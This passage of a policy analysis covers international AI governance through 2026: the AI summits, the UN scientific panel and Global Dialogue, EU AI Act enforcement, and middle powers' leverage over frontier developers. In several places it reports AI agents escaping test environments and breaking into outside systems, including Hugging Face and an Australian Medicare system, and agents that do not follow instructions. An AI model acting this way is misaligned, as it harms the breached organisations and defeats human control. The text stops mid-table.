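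Signatures show which countries took part in an agreement, but Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, are more concerned with how much influence countries had. They object to inviting Global Majority countries, broadly those of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, to the sidelines of meetings, or asking them to sign agreements that others have already drafted. By contrast, Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped negotiate the Council of Europe's convention, the first binding treaty on AI, but no Global Majority country had signed it by July 2025. Those five may well have influenced the treaty more than most signatories of a summit declaration influenced its text.

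### The AI summits

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park, and South Korea, France and India held the next three. The summits' official names and the emphasis of their declarations changed over the series.

| Summit | Official name | Signatories of the main text | Developer states | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | 28 countries and the EU | Both signed | Serious and even catastrophic harm from the most capable models |
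| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | 27 countries and the EU, at ministerial level | The United States signed, China did not | Thresholds for severe risk, alongside innovation and inclusion |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | About 60 | China signed, the United States did not | Access, jobs and sustainability, with some attention to safety |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | More than 90 countries | Both signed | Sovereignty, access to AI resources and locally relevant innovation |

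The change was gradual. The Bletchley text already mentioned the gap between rich and poor countries, and the Paris statement still called for AI to be safe. But the first and last declarations give quite different impressions of what the summits were for.

The most specific safety promises came from companies. In Seoul, 16 of them, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu, promised to define thresholds for severe risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Governments at the same summit took first steps toward a network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. The companies' promises were voluntary, and no summit has a way to enforce them. Anthropic backed away from its pledge to pause in the same month as the New Delhi summit.

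Attendance grew along with the number of signatories. Few civil society groups got into Bletchley. India set up working groups beforehand, put sessions by researchers and campaigners on the main program, and opened the event to the public. In *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) credit India for this but found little connection between those sessions and the decisions. Civil society could not attend on the day Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke to heads of state and senior executives. They write that the terms of inclusion "weren't negotiated; they were granted." Hickok and her colleagues work for organizations that want more of this access, but they give enough detail for others to check the complaint.

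They also criticise the summits for having no secretariat, no agreed way of choosing hosts and no system for tracking whether anyone keeps the promises, which is a problem for governments as well. A small foreign ministry can't plan several years of work around an event whose next host and agenda are unknown. Switzerland was confirmed as the 2027 host only during the New Delhi summit. The United Arab Emirates announced that it would co-host the 2027 summit and hold the 2028 one, but Hickok and colleagues still described this as unconfirmed in March 2026.

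The 2027 summit will be in Geneva. Hickok and her colleagues fear that fewer people from the Global Majority will attend, partly because of the cost, and doubt that Switzerland will keep India's focus on the needs of Global Majority countries. A government that cares mostly about severe risks might welcome a change of focus. Either side can get its subject onto the agenda only by persuading Switzerland.

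### Did wider participation dilute safety?

Between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits, the number of signatories more than tripled, and severe risks were no longer the central concern. One explanation is that the newcomers cared more about getting AI than about making it safe. The consultations before the UN's Global Dialogue, which drew over 1,500 written submissions, partly support this. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry et al., 2026) reports that governments were the only group to put building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

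Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) make a more general argument for small groups in *Network architecture for global AI policy*. They argue that like-minded allies can cooperate most deeply and that forums with more countries have less common ground. They favor many overlapping groups over one central body. The UN's advisory body partly agreed, calling selective membership understandable while governments were still experimenting.

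But the sharpest turn away from safety came from a developer state. At the Paris summit, US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States refused to sign the summit's statement. Britain also refused, partly because it thought the text dealt too little with national security. A year later the United States did sign in New Delhi, where the commitments were voluntary and nobody would track them. A government that opposes global rules for AI is unlikely to sign anything much stronger, whether 30 or 90 other countries take part.

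The claim that newcomers diluted the agenda also conflicts with the complaint that they have no influence, since they could not have changed the agenda without any. Most likely, the host has real influence and most guests have little. India could move access to the top of the program because it was running the summit, which Kenya could not have done as a guest.

A country can host a forum and still not get the outcome it wants. South Africa held the G20 presidency in 2025 and set up a task force on AI, data governance and sustainable development. *From Davos to New Delhi, Rupture of Global Order Tests AI Governance* (Gillwald, 2026) reports that the task force and the G20's digital economy group both failed to produce the ministerial declarations South Africa wanted. They ended instead with chair's statements, which a presidency issues when the members can't all agree. These statements kept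 few actions on equality or sustainability. Gillwald, who founded a South African research institute, blames the dominant Western democracies and the threat of American funding cuts. On this account, powerful countries diluted the development agenda, which is the reverse of the usual accusation.

Supporters of the wider agenda reply that the early summits dealt only with what worried developers. The advisory body named subjects that the major initiatives had neglected, including access to computing power, the data used to train models, discrimination against marginalized groups, and AI in armed conflict. In its poll of experts, those from Western countries ranked the risks differently from those elsewhere. The African Union's 2024 strategy, as Okolo and Raji summarize it, has four groups of risks: environmental damage, failures such as bias and weak data protection, structural harms such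 as unemployment, and threats to African values. Their examples do not include help with building weapons or loss of control over AI.

This shows that the early agenda was incomplete, but not that severe risks concern only the countries that develop frontier AI. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all signed the Bletchley Declaration, and the September 2026 call for international controls came mostly from countries without frontier developers. A country with few hospitals and a small cyber agency arguably has more to fear from a pandemic or a wave of automated cyberattacks than the United States does. Putting capacity first can also support safety, since a government needs skilled staff and computers before it can test a model.

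Four summits are too few to separate the effect of wider participation from that of new hosts and a new American president. Wider participation probably changed what countries discussed at the summits, but it doesn't explain why the summits didn't bind developers. The Bletchley Declaration, signed by 28 countries and focused mainly on safety, didn't bind them either.

### How the UN chose its scientific panel

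In August 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution creating a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI governance (ITU, *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, 2025). The panel assesses evidence, and governments can discuss that evidence in the dialogue.

More than 2,600 people were candidates for the panel's 40 places. Two UN agencies and the UN's technology office reviewed them, and Secretary-General António Guterres recommended a list, according to AP (2026). The Assembly approved the list on February 12, 2026, by 117 votes to 2. China, Russia and most American allies voted in favor. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 member states did not vote.

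Because the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, no government could remove an individual name. Guterres therefore had more influence over the membership than any one country, including the United States. Ukraine abstained because it objected to the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, whom it accused of close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank.

The United States objected more broadly. Its representative called the two bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). She wanted the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. Her government also complained that the selection was not transparent and said it would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

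The complaint about transparency has some merit, and Britain, which supported the panel, asked it to agree on working procedures and publish them. The fear of ceding authority is harder to justify, because the panel cannot regulate anyone and its mandate bars it from recommending policies. The United States may have been worried less about the panel than about what the UN might build on it later.

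Four of the 40 members come from developer states, two from each. Eight come from Africa, a very different balance from the seven initiatives in the 2024 count. But nationality is an imperfect guide to a scientist's outlook. Adji Bousso Dieng, listed under Senegal, and Aleksandra Korolova, listed under Latvia, are both professors at Princeton.

### What the panel found

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released a preliminary report on July 1. The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Its first full report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

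The panel prominently warned that AI capabilities are improving much faster than ways of managing them, that this gap could lead to catastrophic outcomes, and that there are no reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems. It found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and growing evidence that some already don't. It also covered sexual deepfakes, mental health, jobs and the loss of languages. A body with members from 37 countries could therefore discuss both agendas at once. However, its members were scientists speaking for themselves, and ministers with budgets to defend might have found this harder.

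The panel also explained why a seat so often gives a country little influence. It concluded that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models or to "participate meaningfully in their governance." Officials who can't judge the quality of a company's safety test have little to contribute to a discussion of tests. The panel can help by giving every government the same evidence, but that evidence goes out of date quickly. Its report came out on July 1, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and before Australia knew about the Medicare breach.

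### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. Tanner and colleagues describe it as the first international forum on AI to include all 193 member states. Sessions covered the opportunities of AI, the divide between countries, safety, and human rights and oversight. The European Union sent a senior official who warned against a race to the bottom. The United States took part at working level, and its speaker, a White House adviser, talked mainly about adoption and economic growth.

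The main proposal was a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would link existing initiatives without creating a new regulator. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) concludes that such a forum cannot impose binding limits on the United States or China. But it could help other countries make their rules compatible, so that a developer in Nairobi or Bogotá would not need a separate certificate for every market.

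Costa Rica suggested a modest first goal of "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Governments would agree on shared terms, comparable categories of risk, similar documentation, incident reports that other countries can use, and tests in many languages. The next session, in New York in May 2027, will show whether the forum gives small countries a voice. If it adopts something like this proposal, Costa Rica, with about five million people, will have changed the outcome.

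The advisory body had recommended two meetings a year, where governments could also report serious AI incidents to one another. However, the dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, while the panel has three years. Tanner and colleagues report, without naming the speakers, that some participants at a closed meeting of policy experts in July saw Geneva as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance, while others found the discussion too abstract.

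### The Security Council and the November vote

The Security Council is the only UN body that could impose obligations on a developer state, but both developer states, the United States and China, can veto its resolutions. When the Council met on AI on September 23, 2026, they disagreed about whether the subject needed international rules at all. According to the Russian technology news site CNews, in *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), Trump's science adviser warned against a drift toward global governance, while China asked for limits and close cooperation on safety. Fu Cong, China's ambassador, said the opposing position helped certain major powers try to preserve their technological superiority through monopoly.

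China's position would be tested only if the United States changed its mind and proposed, for example, inspections of training runs in both countries. The meeting gave the Security Council's ten elected members a chance to speak, but there was little prospect of a decision. Most governments have no vote on the Council.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the Council that day, the Associated Press reported. Company leaders have also gained seats elsewhere. In June, France brought executives from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, to a working lunch with G7 leaders. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea took part in the summit as partner countries. The AI for Good Global Commission, which focuses mainly on the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, held its first meeting in July. The roughly 44 participants included presidents, UN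 officials and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic.

Hearing from companies makes sense, but executives accept no obligation by attending a summit. The G7 already has a voluntary system through which developers report on how they manage risks. Its members updated the system in May 2026, but the leaders' texts from the June summit didn't mention it.

In late November the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, voted 79 to 57 to approve a Russian-drafted resolution on the UN's role in AI. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47 abstentions, citing the UN, while Russian outlets give 42. Brazil, India and China voted in favor, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). The full Assembly was due to take up the text in December.

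The resolution's title expresses support for the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, which European governments had backed in February. In November the European Union and the United States objected to the text. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, who is not a neutral source, said that Western states disliked the passages on sharing technology and preventing a few companies and countries from monopolizing AI. Some governments may have objected mainly to the sponsors, who included Belarus and North Korea. The vote was much closer than the one in February, and governments that had agreed on having a panel evidently did not all agree on what the UN should do next.

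Countries that mainly use AI can outvote the United States in the UN General Assembly, which gives them more of a say there than in almost any other forum. But the Assembly's resolutions on AI are recommendations, so even a near-unanimous vote would not require OpenAI to change anything.

### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

The United States and China are also building their own groups. The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI equipment and rare earths. Ten partners joined at its second summit in June 2026, including Argentina, Germany, Kazakhstan, Panama and the EU, bringing the total to 24. All ten, even Germany, signed a non-binding declaration that was already six months old.

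Members of Pax Silica hope for easier trade in chips and minerals. The State Department expects to support three projects through a fund, at $1 million to $50 million each. The first is a system to speed up shipments of chips and minerals, starting with a pilot in Panama's ports and customs service. Many signatories also want reassurance about access to American models after the June order on Fable 5, according to Tanner and colleagues. Several experts at the July meeting questioned what Pax Silica offers, given that it has no public plan.

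China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and a year later its 29 founding members signed the agreement to establish it. Its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai. China presents it as a partnership that helps countries build their own AI rather than an exclusive club. Experts at the July meeting were skeptical, noting that it had no Western members and few African ones, and some thought it was more about appearances than clear commitments. They suggested that China has so far helped other countries more by releasing open models, which countries can use without joining an organization.

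Neither group does much about safety. Alongside the June summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement favoring a pro-growth approach to AI. At its July conference, China's government released an action plan that covers security governance as one of eight areas, but the plan is separate from the new organization. By August, neither group had announced anything that would require a developer to test a model, report an incident or stop a training run.

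Chinese interest in safety is clearer in other places. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the Chinese-led World Internet Conference, proposes a system centered on the UN and covers major global risks. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the work. The paper also counts the World AI Cooperation Organization as a Chinese contribution to global governance, though a separate organization in Shanghai could just as easily compete with the UN for members' time and attention.

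An implementing country that joins either group may get chips, investment or technical help, but membership doesn't yet give it any influence over how the sponsor's own companies train and release their models. Washington's warning against engaging with rival initiatives could also make it harder for members of the two groups to work together on safety, even on uncontroversial matters such as telling each other about an AI agent running out of control in a hospital's computers.

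## What a country without a frontier developer can bargain with

A seat at a summit rarely changes what a developer does, so a government that wants to influence one has to offer or threaten something. It has leverage if it can harm a developer or developer state, or withhold something either needs, without doing itself more harm than it can bear. That last condition rules out many threats that seem strong. If a country could stop the world's chip production only by wrecking its own economy, few people would expect it to carry out the threat.

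A country's bargaining power also depends on how much its demands would cost the developer compared with what the developer earns there. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer makes €2 billion a year in profit in one market and a new safety rule there would cost it €300 million a year. It would object but comply. If it made only €20 million there, it would leave. The developer's home government can also change the outcome by threatening the regulator, which may then drop the rule before the developer has to choose between complying and leaving.

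Countries without a frontier developer have four possible sources of leverage: rules for their own market, control over part of the chip supply chain, sites and electricity for data centers, and the trust of both rivals.

### What the EU requires

The European Union, with about 450 million consumers, has the strongest market leverage of any bloc without a frontier developer. Its AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them adversarially, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the risks as chemical, biological, radiological and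 nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a provider to correct problems. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that it can restrict a model's access to the market and fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with annual sales of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

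A voluntary Code of Practice explains how a provider can meet the duties, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. But Schwab and colleagues point out that following the code, unlike following an official EU technical standard, does not create a legal presumption that a company has complied. No such standard exists yet for general-purpose models, so the most detailed part of the European system binds only the companies that chose to sign.

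### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of getting its powers. It asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to August 29, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives August 24. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, so he may have seen the letters.

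In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), which relays the Euronews report without independent verification, says that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office considered the documents insufficient.

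It is unclear whether the law covers these incidents. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers think this exemption covers the escaped agents. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a different reading from a Commission official, who said the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face. If a court agreed, the EU would have some authority over models that companies have never offered for sale, which no other implementing country clearly has. Otherwise, the AI Act would have the same gap as most release-based rules.

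By late November the Commission had followed up by asking both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, how the companies had changed their safety practices, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also describes an open letter urging EU leaders to follow the questions with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. The newsletter comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules. The Commission does not appear to have taken any of those steps by early December.

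So far the EU's leverage has mainly produced information, which is still useful. In July both companies told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* in The Indian Express. Australia, which had no comparable law, heard about the Medicare breach four weeks after OpenAI had recorded it. The incidents were different, and OpenAI may simply have handled one better than the other. But a company has a reason to report promptly to a regulator that will soon be able to fine it.

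### American pressure

The United States treats European digital regulation as a trade dispute. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative threatened to use "every tool at its disposal" against what it called discrimination, and named European companies that benefit from the American market, including SAP, Siemens and Spotify. TechRadar's *EU gears up for even more tough tech enforcement in 2026* notes that the list also included Mistral, the European company closest to being a frontier developer. The United States also imposed travel restrictions on several Europeans, including former commissioner Thierry Breton.

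Tariffs are the main threat. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, hinted that the United States would lower its 50 percent tariffs on steel and aluminum only if the EU relaxed its digital rules (Mondaq's *The EU’s Upcoming Tech Sovereignty Regulations Could Further Disrupt US-EU Trade Negotiations*). In February 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France said an American attack over digital regulation was certain (The Indian Express' *Europe worries about another Trump blowup, this one on tech*, 2026). In June President Trump threatened 100 percent tariffs on EU countries planning new taxes on digital services (Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*). In July he complained that fines on American companies were unfair and announced an investigation of EU trade practices that can lead to tariffs (CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*).

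Nearly all of this concerns other laws: the Digital Services Act on illegal content, the Digital Markets Act on competition, and digital taxes. It shows what consequences the EU might face if it imposed a large fine on OpenAI, but not that Washington would react as strongly to a safety rule. American officials might find it awkward to defend a company whose AI agents had also just broken into American systems.

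European leaders have also become less cautious. Raw Story's *'Tide is turning'* (2026), citing Politico, reported on November 27 that they were open to a fight with Trump over a digital tax. The Democrats had won both chambers of Congress that month, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centers, according to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report. Trump still largely controls tariffs, so the election changes the mood more than the immediate cost of retaliation.

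### Does a European rule change models elsewhere?

Companies sometimes apply EU rules worldwide because doing so costs less than running two versions of a product. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect. The usual example is the GDPR, the EU's data protection law of 2016. Firms had to rebuild the systems in which they stored and processed personal data, and then had little reason to keep a weaker system for other countries.

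Schwab and colleagues set out an argument that an AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork, giving European customers full risk assessments and everyone else the minimum. Producing a second set of documents is cheap because the expensive part, training the model, is already finished. A Kenyan user would then get nothing from the European rule.

The argument works for documentation but much less well for safeguards. If a developer trains its model to refuse to help with biological weapons because the EU requires it, the model will refuse wherever it is used. Schwab and colleagues cite research finding that the code's safety measures all apply to the model itself, so making a separate version for each market would be expensive. A company could still switch off an outer safeguard, such as a filter that screens requests, for customers outside Europe. The EU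 also has to specify its demands early, since changing a finished model costs far more than changing a plan.

### What twenty jurisdictions have put into law

Few other governments have tried to use their markets this way. Between June 8 and July 30, 2026, Schwab and colleagues searched the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of twenty jurisdictions, counting the EU as one. They recorded individual provisions on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded where they searched and found nothing. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

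Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions in the study had provisions in at least three areas, but only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. Only the EU and South Korea had economy-wide laws in force that required model providers to assess risks. EU law also binds providers in France and Germany, which are separate entries in the study. Brazil and Australia have binding rules on risk assessment too, but neither country's rules apply to the company that trained the model. Brazil's cover AI in its courts and synthetic election material, and Australia's apply to suppliers of internet services.

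The other areas look similar:

- Of 136 provisions on evaluation, six were binding. Ninety of the 136 allowed or required self-assessment, so a company could often check its own work.
- Of 127 prohibitions, 90 banned a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. About half of the bans on uses were binding, against a fifth of the bans on capabilities.
- Half of the jurisdictions had no duty of their own to report serious incidents. Outside the EU, no model provider had a binding duty to report them.

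Most governments without a frontier developer regulate the bank or hospital that uses a model, because they already had authority over banks and hospitals. This focus on use limits their leverage over how models are developed. A regulator can test for a capability before release, but can punish a forbidden use only after someone has tried it.

The study is inconsistent about South Korea. Its summary says that no jurisdiction outside the EU places developers under a binding duty to evaluate, but its detailed findings list an article of Korea's 2025 AI law that does apply to developers. The framework also draws heavily on EU law, which makes the EU look more complete than it might by another standard. It leaves out defense and national security, where some governments may have stronger, unpublished rules.

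Kenya, Brazil, Chile and Nigeria have drafted bills that would impose mandatory duties on providers, but none had passed by the end of July. Two Chilean experts told Schwab and colleagues that they did not expect their country's bill to advance in its present form. Even if Kenya's bill passes, a developer could decide that the Kenyan market is too small to justify the cost of complying.

A more modest alternative is for a government to set conditions on the AI it buys. Japan's guideline on buying generative AI requires tests before release and again after a major model update, but only from suppliers to the government. A ministry does not need a new law to refuse a contract, and the US government would find it harder to call that refusal an attack on American companies. But a developer that does not want the contract can ignore the conditions.

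### Who controls the chip machines and the memory

Frontier developers depend on goods that neither the United States nor China can fully supply alone. Lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon, are the clearest example. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and TSMC needs them to produce the leading AI chips. The Dutch government could in principle refuse to license exports of these machines.

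The machines also depend on American technology. An ASML subsidiary in San Diego makes their light source, and US export rules cover some foreign-made goods that contain American parts or were made with American technology. The US government has used these rules and diplomatic pressure to keep the most advanced machines out of China. Supplying a machine requires both the United States and the Netherlands, so either country can stop a sale.

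A Dutch refusal would also hurt Taiwan before it hurt any developer in California, because most of the factories that use these machines to make AI chips are in Taiwan. Machines already in use would keep running for a while, and developers would feel the shortage only as new factories fell behind schedule. But ASML would lose its customers' trust immediately, and if the United States retaliated by withholding light sources, the company could not deliver new machines to anyone.

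High-bandwidth memory is a more immediate chokepoint. These stacks of memory chips sit beside an AI processor and feed it data, and without them the processor is nearly useless. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the world's supply. If they stopped deliveries, Nvidia would run short of memory within months.

If South Korea withheld its high-bandwidth memory, the American company Micron, which also makes it, could not replace the supply quickly. But Micron would gain customers, and South Korea, whose largest export is semiconductors, might never win all of them back. South Korea also relies on the United States for its defense, and its chip factories use American equipment. Samsung and SK Hynix need American permission to bring some of that equipment into their large factories in China. In December 2024 the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory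 to China, including memory made in South Korea.

Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that countries with strong positions in the chip supply chain have real leverage, but that using it would be "economically suicidal". He adds that they might still try it if the next few years went badly enough for them. His assessment of the economic damage seems right for a complete halt in deliveries. Smaller threats, such as slower licensing, would invite less retaliation but probably achieve less. A government that wants prompt warning of AI incidents is unlikely to risk its main export industry to get it.

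### Exchanging sites and power for access

Developers also need land, electricity and permits for data centers. A country that can provide these could ask for guaranteed access to the best models in return. Forethought, which proposes this exchange, expects companies to like it because important data centers abroad would give them more leverage in disputes with their own government. It wants host countries to insist on the same commercial terms that American companies get, and on comparable access for their armed forces.

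A host country's bargaining position should improve once the company has built there. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described this pattern, later known as the obsolescing bargain, in mining and oil. A company can choose among countries before it invests, but it cannot move a mine once it has built one, so the government can then demand better terms.

Data centers fit the pattern only partly. The building and the power lines stay where they are, but the chips, which make up much of the cost, lose their value within a few years as better ones appear. If the host country demanded too much, the company could decline to replace them. The United States also controls the export of the chips, so the host needs US permission to open the data center and to keep it up to date. The company can also move much of its computing work to another country over the network.

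A company also cannot keep a guarantee that its government orders it to break. Anthropic had good reason to keep serving its foreign customers in June, but it had to obey the order to cut them off. A host country would need the US government to make the promise as well, or at least a contract that keeps a model running on local machines if the company withdraws. Developers would probably resist such a contract because it would leave a copy of their most valuable weights in another country's possession.

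Countries also compete to host data centres. If Norway asks for guaranteed access and Malaysia asks only for jobs, a developer would choose Malaysia unless Norwegian electricity is much cheaper. Guaranteed access also does not ensure safety. A government could use all its bargaining power to secure access and have none left to ask for incident reports.

### Checking an agreement between rivals

Suppose the United States and China agreed that neither would train a model above a certain capability. Each would want proof that the other was complying, but neither would want the other's inspectors in its laboratories, where they could learn how its best models work. A third state that both trusted might inspect both and report only whether it had found a violation.

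Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that brokering between rivals is more valuable because AI models are hard to interpret. Even someone with a model's full weights often can't explain why it gives a particular answer, so nobody can settle a question about its safety just by inspecting the weights. Regulators rely instead on tests, audits and certificates, as they do with medicines that scientists do not fully understand. Whoever runs those procedures gains influence, and Tran thinks that technically capable countries with ties to both rivals, such as South Korea, Singapore and India, are well placed to run them.

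She describes three strategies. A country can delay its choice between the American and Chinese systems, align with one of them only on particular issues, or translate between their rules so that both can accept the same procedure. All three require a country to stay on good terms with both sides. In China's view, many of America's allies don't meet that requirement, and South Korea's military alliance with the United States makes it doubtful that South Korea does.

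In the mid-1980s, Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania offered to help monitor a halt to American and Soviet nuclear tests. The Soviet Union, which had stopped testing at the time, welcomed the offer, but the United States wanted to continue testing and turned it down. This precedent is discouraging for countries without a frontier developer, because the six countries' help was useful only if both sides wanted an agreement.

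The same is true of AI now. The dialogue that Washington and Beijing set up in September contains no limits, so there is nothing yet for Singapore to verify. If they did agree on limits, the verifier's leverage would still be narrow. It could refuse to certify a side that cheated, but if it used its position to demand cheaper models or a seat in the talks, it would stop looking neutral. Neutrality therefore gives a country a useful job more than a threat. It could still give that country some influence over what the inspectors measure, and information that almost no other government has. (Certification of whole countries, rather than of an agreement between two, is a separate proposal.)

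### Leicht's case for working at home

Anton Leicht thinks AI safety advocates have spent years trying to influence development in the United States and China through middle powers, a strategy he says was always doubtful and is now untenable. His main example is the EU AI Act. He rates its Code of Practice highly as a technical tool, but expects frontier developers to get around any rule that becomes burdensome by asking the US administration for help.

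Leicht also thinks the GDPR succeeded where later laws may not because rules aimed at foreign companies work best when few politicians are paying attention. By the time anyone objects, officials have negotiated the details, companies have built compliance departments, and the system is hard to remove. AI is now far too prominent for that, and American officials watch closely for foreign attempts to regulate their companies. He doubts that even a Democratic administration would encourage the Europeans.

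He thinks the effort also does harm. American safety advocates have to answer the charge of wanting to import European rules. Advocates in middle powers lose credibility on every other issue, he says, because they ask their governments to use scarce influence on a global cause. He cites a proposal from two safety organizations, Conjecture and ControlAI, for middle powers to threaten critical digital infrastructure to restrain an ally. He thinks the organizations are honest about what would be necessary, and takes this as evidence that the whole approach is unrealistic.

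Leicht would rather have governments make the use of AI safe at home. Criminals may target rich countries whose governments have been slow to prepare, so those countries should invest in defenses against misuse and speed up technology that guards against harmful AI capabilities. They should also prepare for foreign AI companies to take income that local workers now earn and their governments now tax. The United States could tax those companies, but a country without a frontier developer may be unable to. He fears that countries that feel desperate may start conflicts that make AI development more dangerous everywhere.

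The Medicare breach supports part of this. The agent got in through a flaw in a public website, which Australia could have fixed without OpenAI's involvement. A rule for OpenAI applies only to that company, while good defenses also work against Chinese models, criminals and future models.

### Replies to Leicht

Leicht wrote before the AI Office could enforce the rules for general-purpose models. The EU has delayed its rules for high-risk uses to December 2027 and, for some products, August 2028, which fits his account. But the powers over general-purpose models took effect on time, and the Commission used them within weeks, despite months of threats about European digital law. His prediction concerned rules that become burdensome, though, and answering the Commission's questions takes little effort. A better test will be whether the Commission orders a developer to change or withdraw a model.

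The study of twenty jurisdictions supports Leicht more than its conclusions suggest. Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close many gaps in their own law without waiting for an international agreement. But most existing rules apply to AI users, and few governments have tried to bind foreign developers. If so, Leicht is warning most middle powers against something they are hardly doing. His warning fits the EU and the safety advocates better than it fits Japan or Singapore.

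Domestic measures also can't replace information from the developer. Australia did not notice the Medicare breach and might never have found it, and a hospital can't prepare for a model whose abilities the developer has not disclosed. A duty to warn foreign governments is a much smaller burden on a company than a limit on training, so even a country with little leverage might secure one. Such warnings would help with the defenses that Leicht wants.

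Forethought proposes a far more ambitious strategy. It thinks American companies are the most likely to develop superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, but that the race with China is uncertain enough that the United States will need its allies. It therefore argues that allies should support American foreign policy, keep supplying chips and chip-making equipment, and demand access to frontier models in return. If the United States refuses, they should be ready to turn to China. The central threat is to sell semiconductor equipment to China, which Forethought admits is far outside what politicians would now consider.

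A threat to side with China would be hard to carry out. ASML would need American light sources for the machines it sold to China. Taiwan, which makes the chips, is the government least able to make the threat credibly, since China claims the island as its own territory. Japan and South Korea would risk their military alliances with the United States. A country with no alternative can only ask for favors, as Forethought rightly says, but China is a poor alternative for several of the countries Forethought has in mind.

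Two of its other proposals are less drastic. Countries could invest in the leading AI companies once they go public, and could build the factories, robots and power equipment that make AI useful. Leicht could agree with the second, because it serves the national interest first. He even leaves open the possibility that countries that become strong this way could later influence AI development.

The most extreme proposal is for allies to hold kill switches for data centers in the United States, so that they could destroy the data centers if Washington cut off access. It is intended for later, when everyone understands the stakes. The kill switches would help enforce an agreement to trade chips for access, which would otherwise be worth little once the United States no longer needed the chips. But the United States would have to accept them while it was still weak enough to need the deal, and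 a false alarm could start a war. Forethought also wants allies to seek a superintelligence that refuses to help crush other countries, but concedes that they would find this very hard to verify.

Leicht is more convincing about what most governments should do with their next budget, because defenses at home help whether or not a foreign company cooperates. The EU is the exception, because it already has a law, staff and a market that developers do not want to lose. Giving those up without testing them would save little.

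### Countries that hold none of the four

The four sources of leverage are very unevenly spread. The entries below are rough judgments, and they describe what a country could use now.

| | Market rules that bind developers | Chip chokepoint | Sites and power | Trusted by both rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
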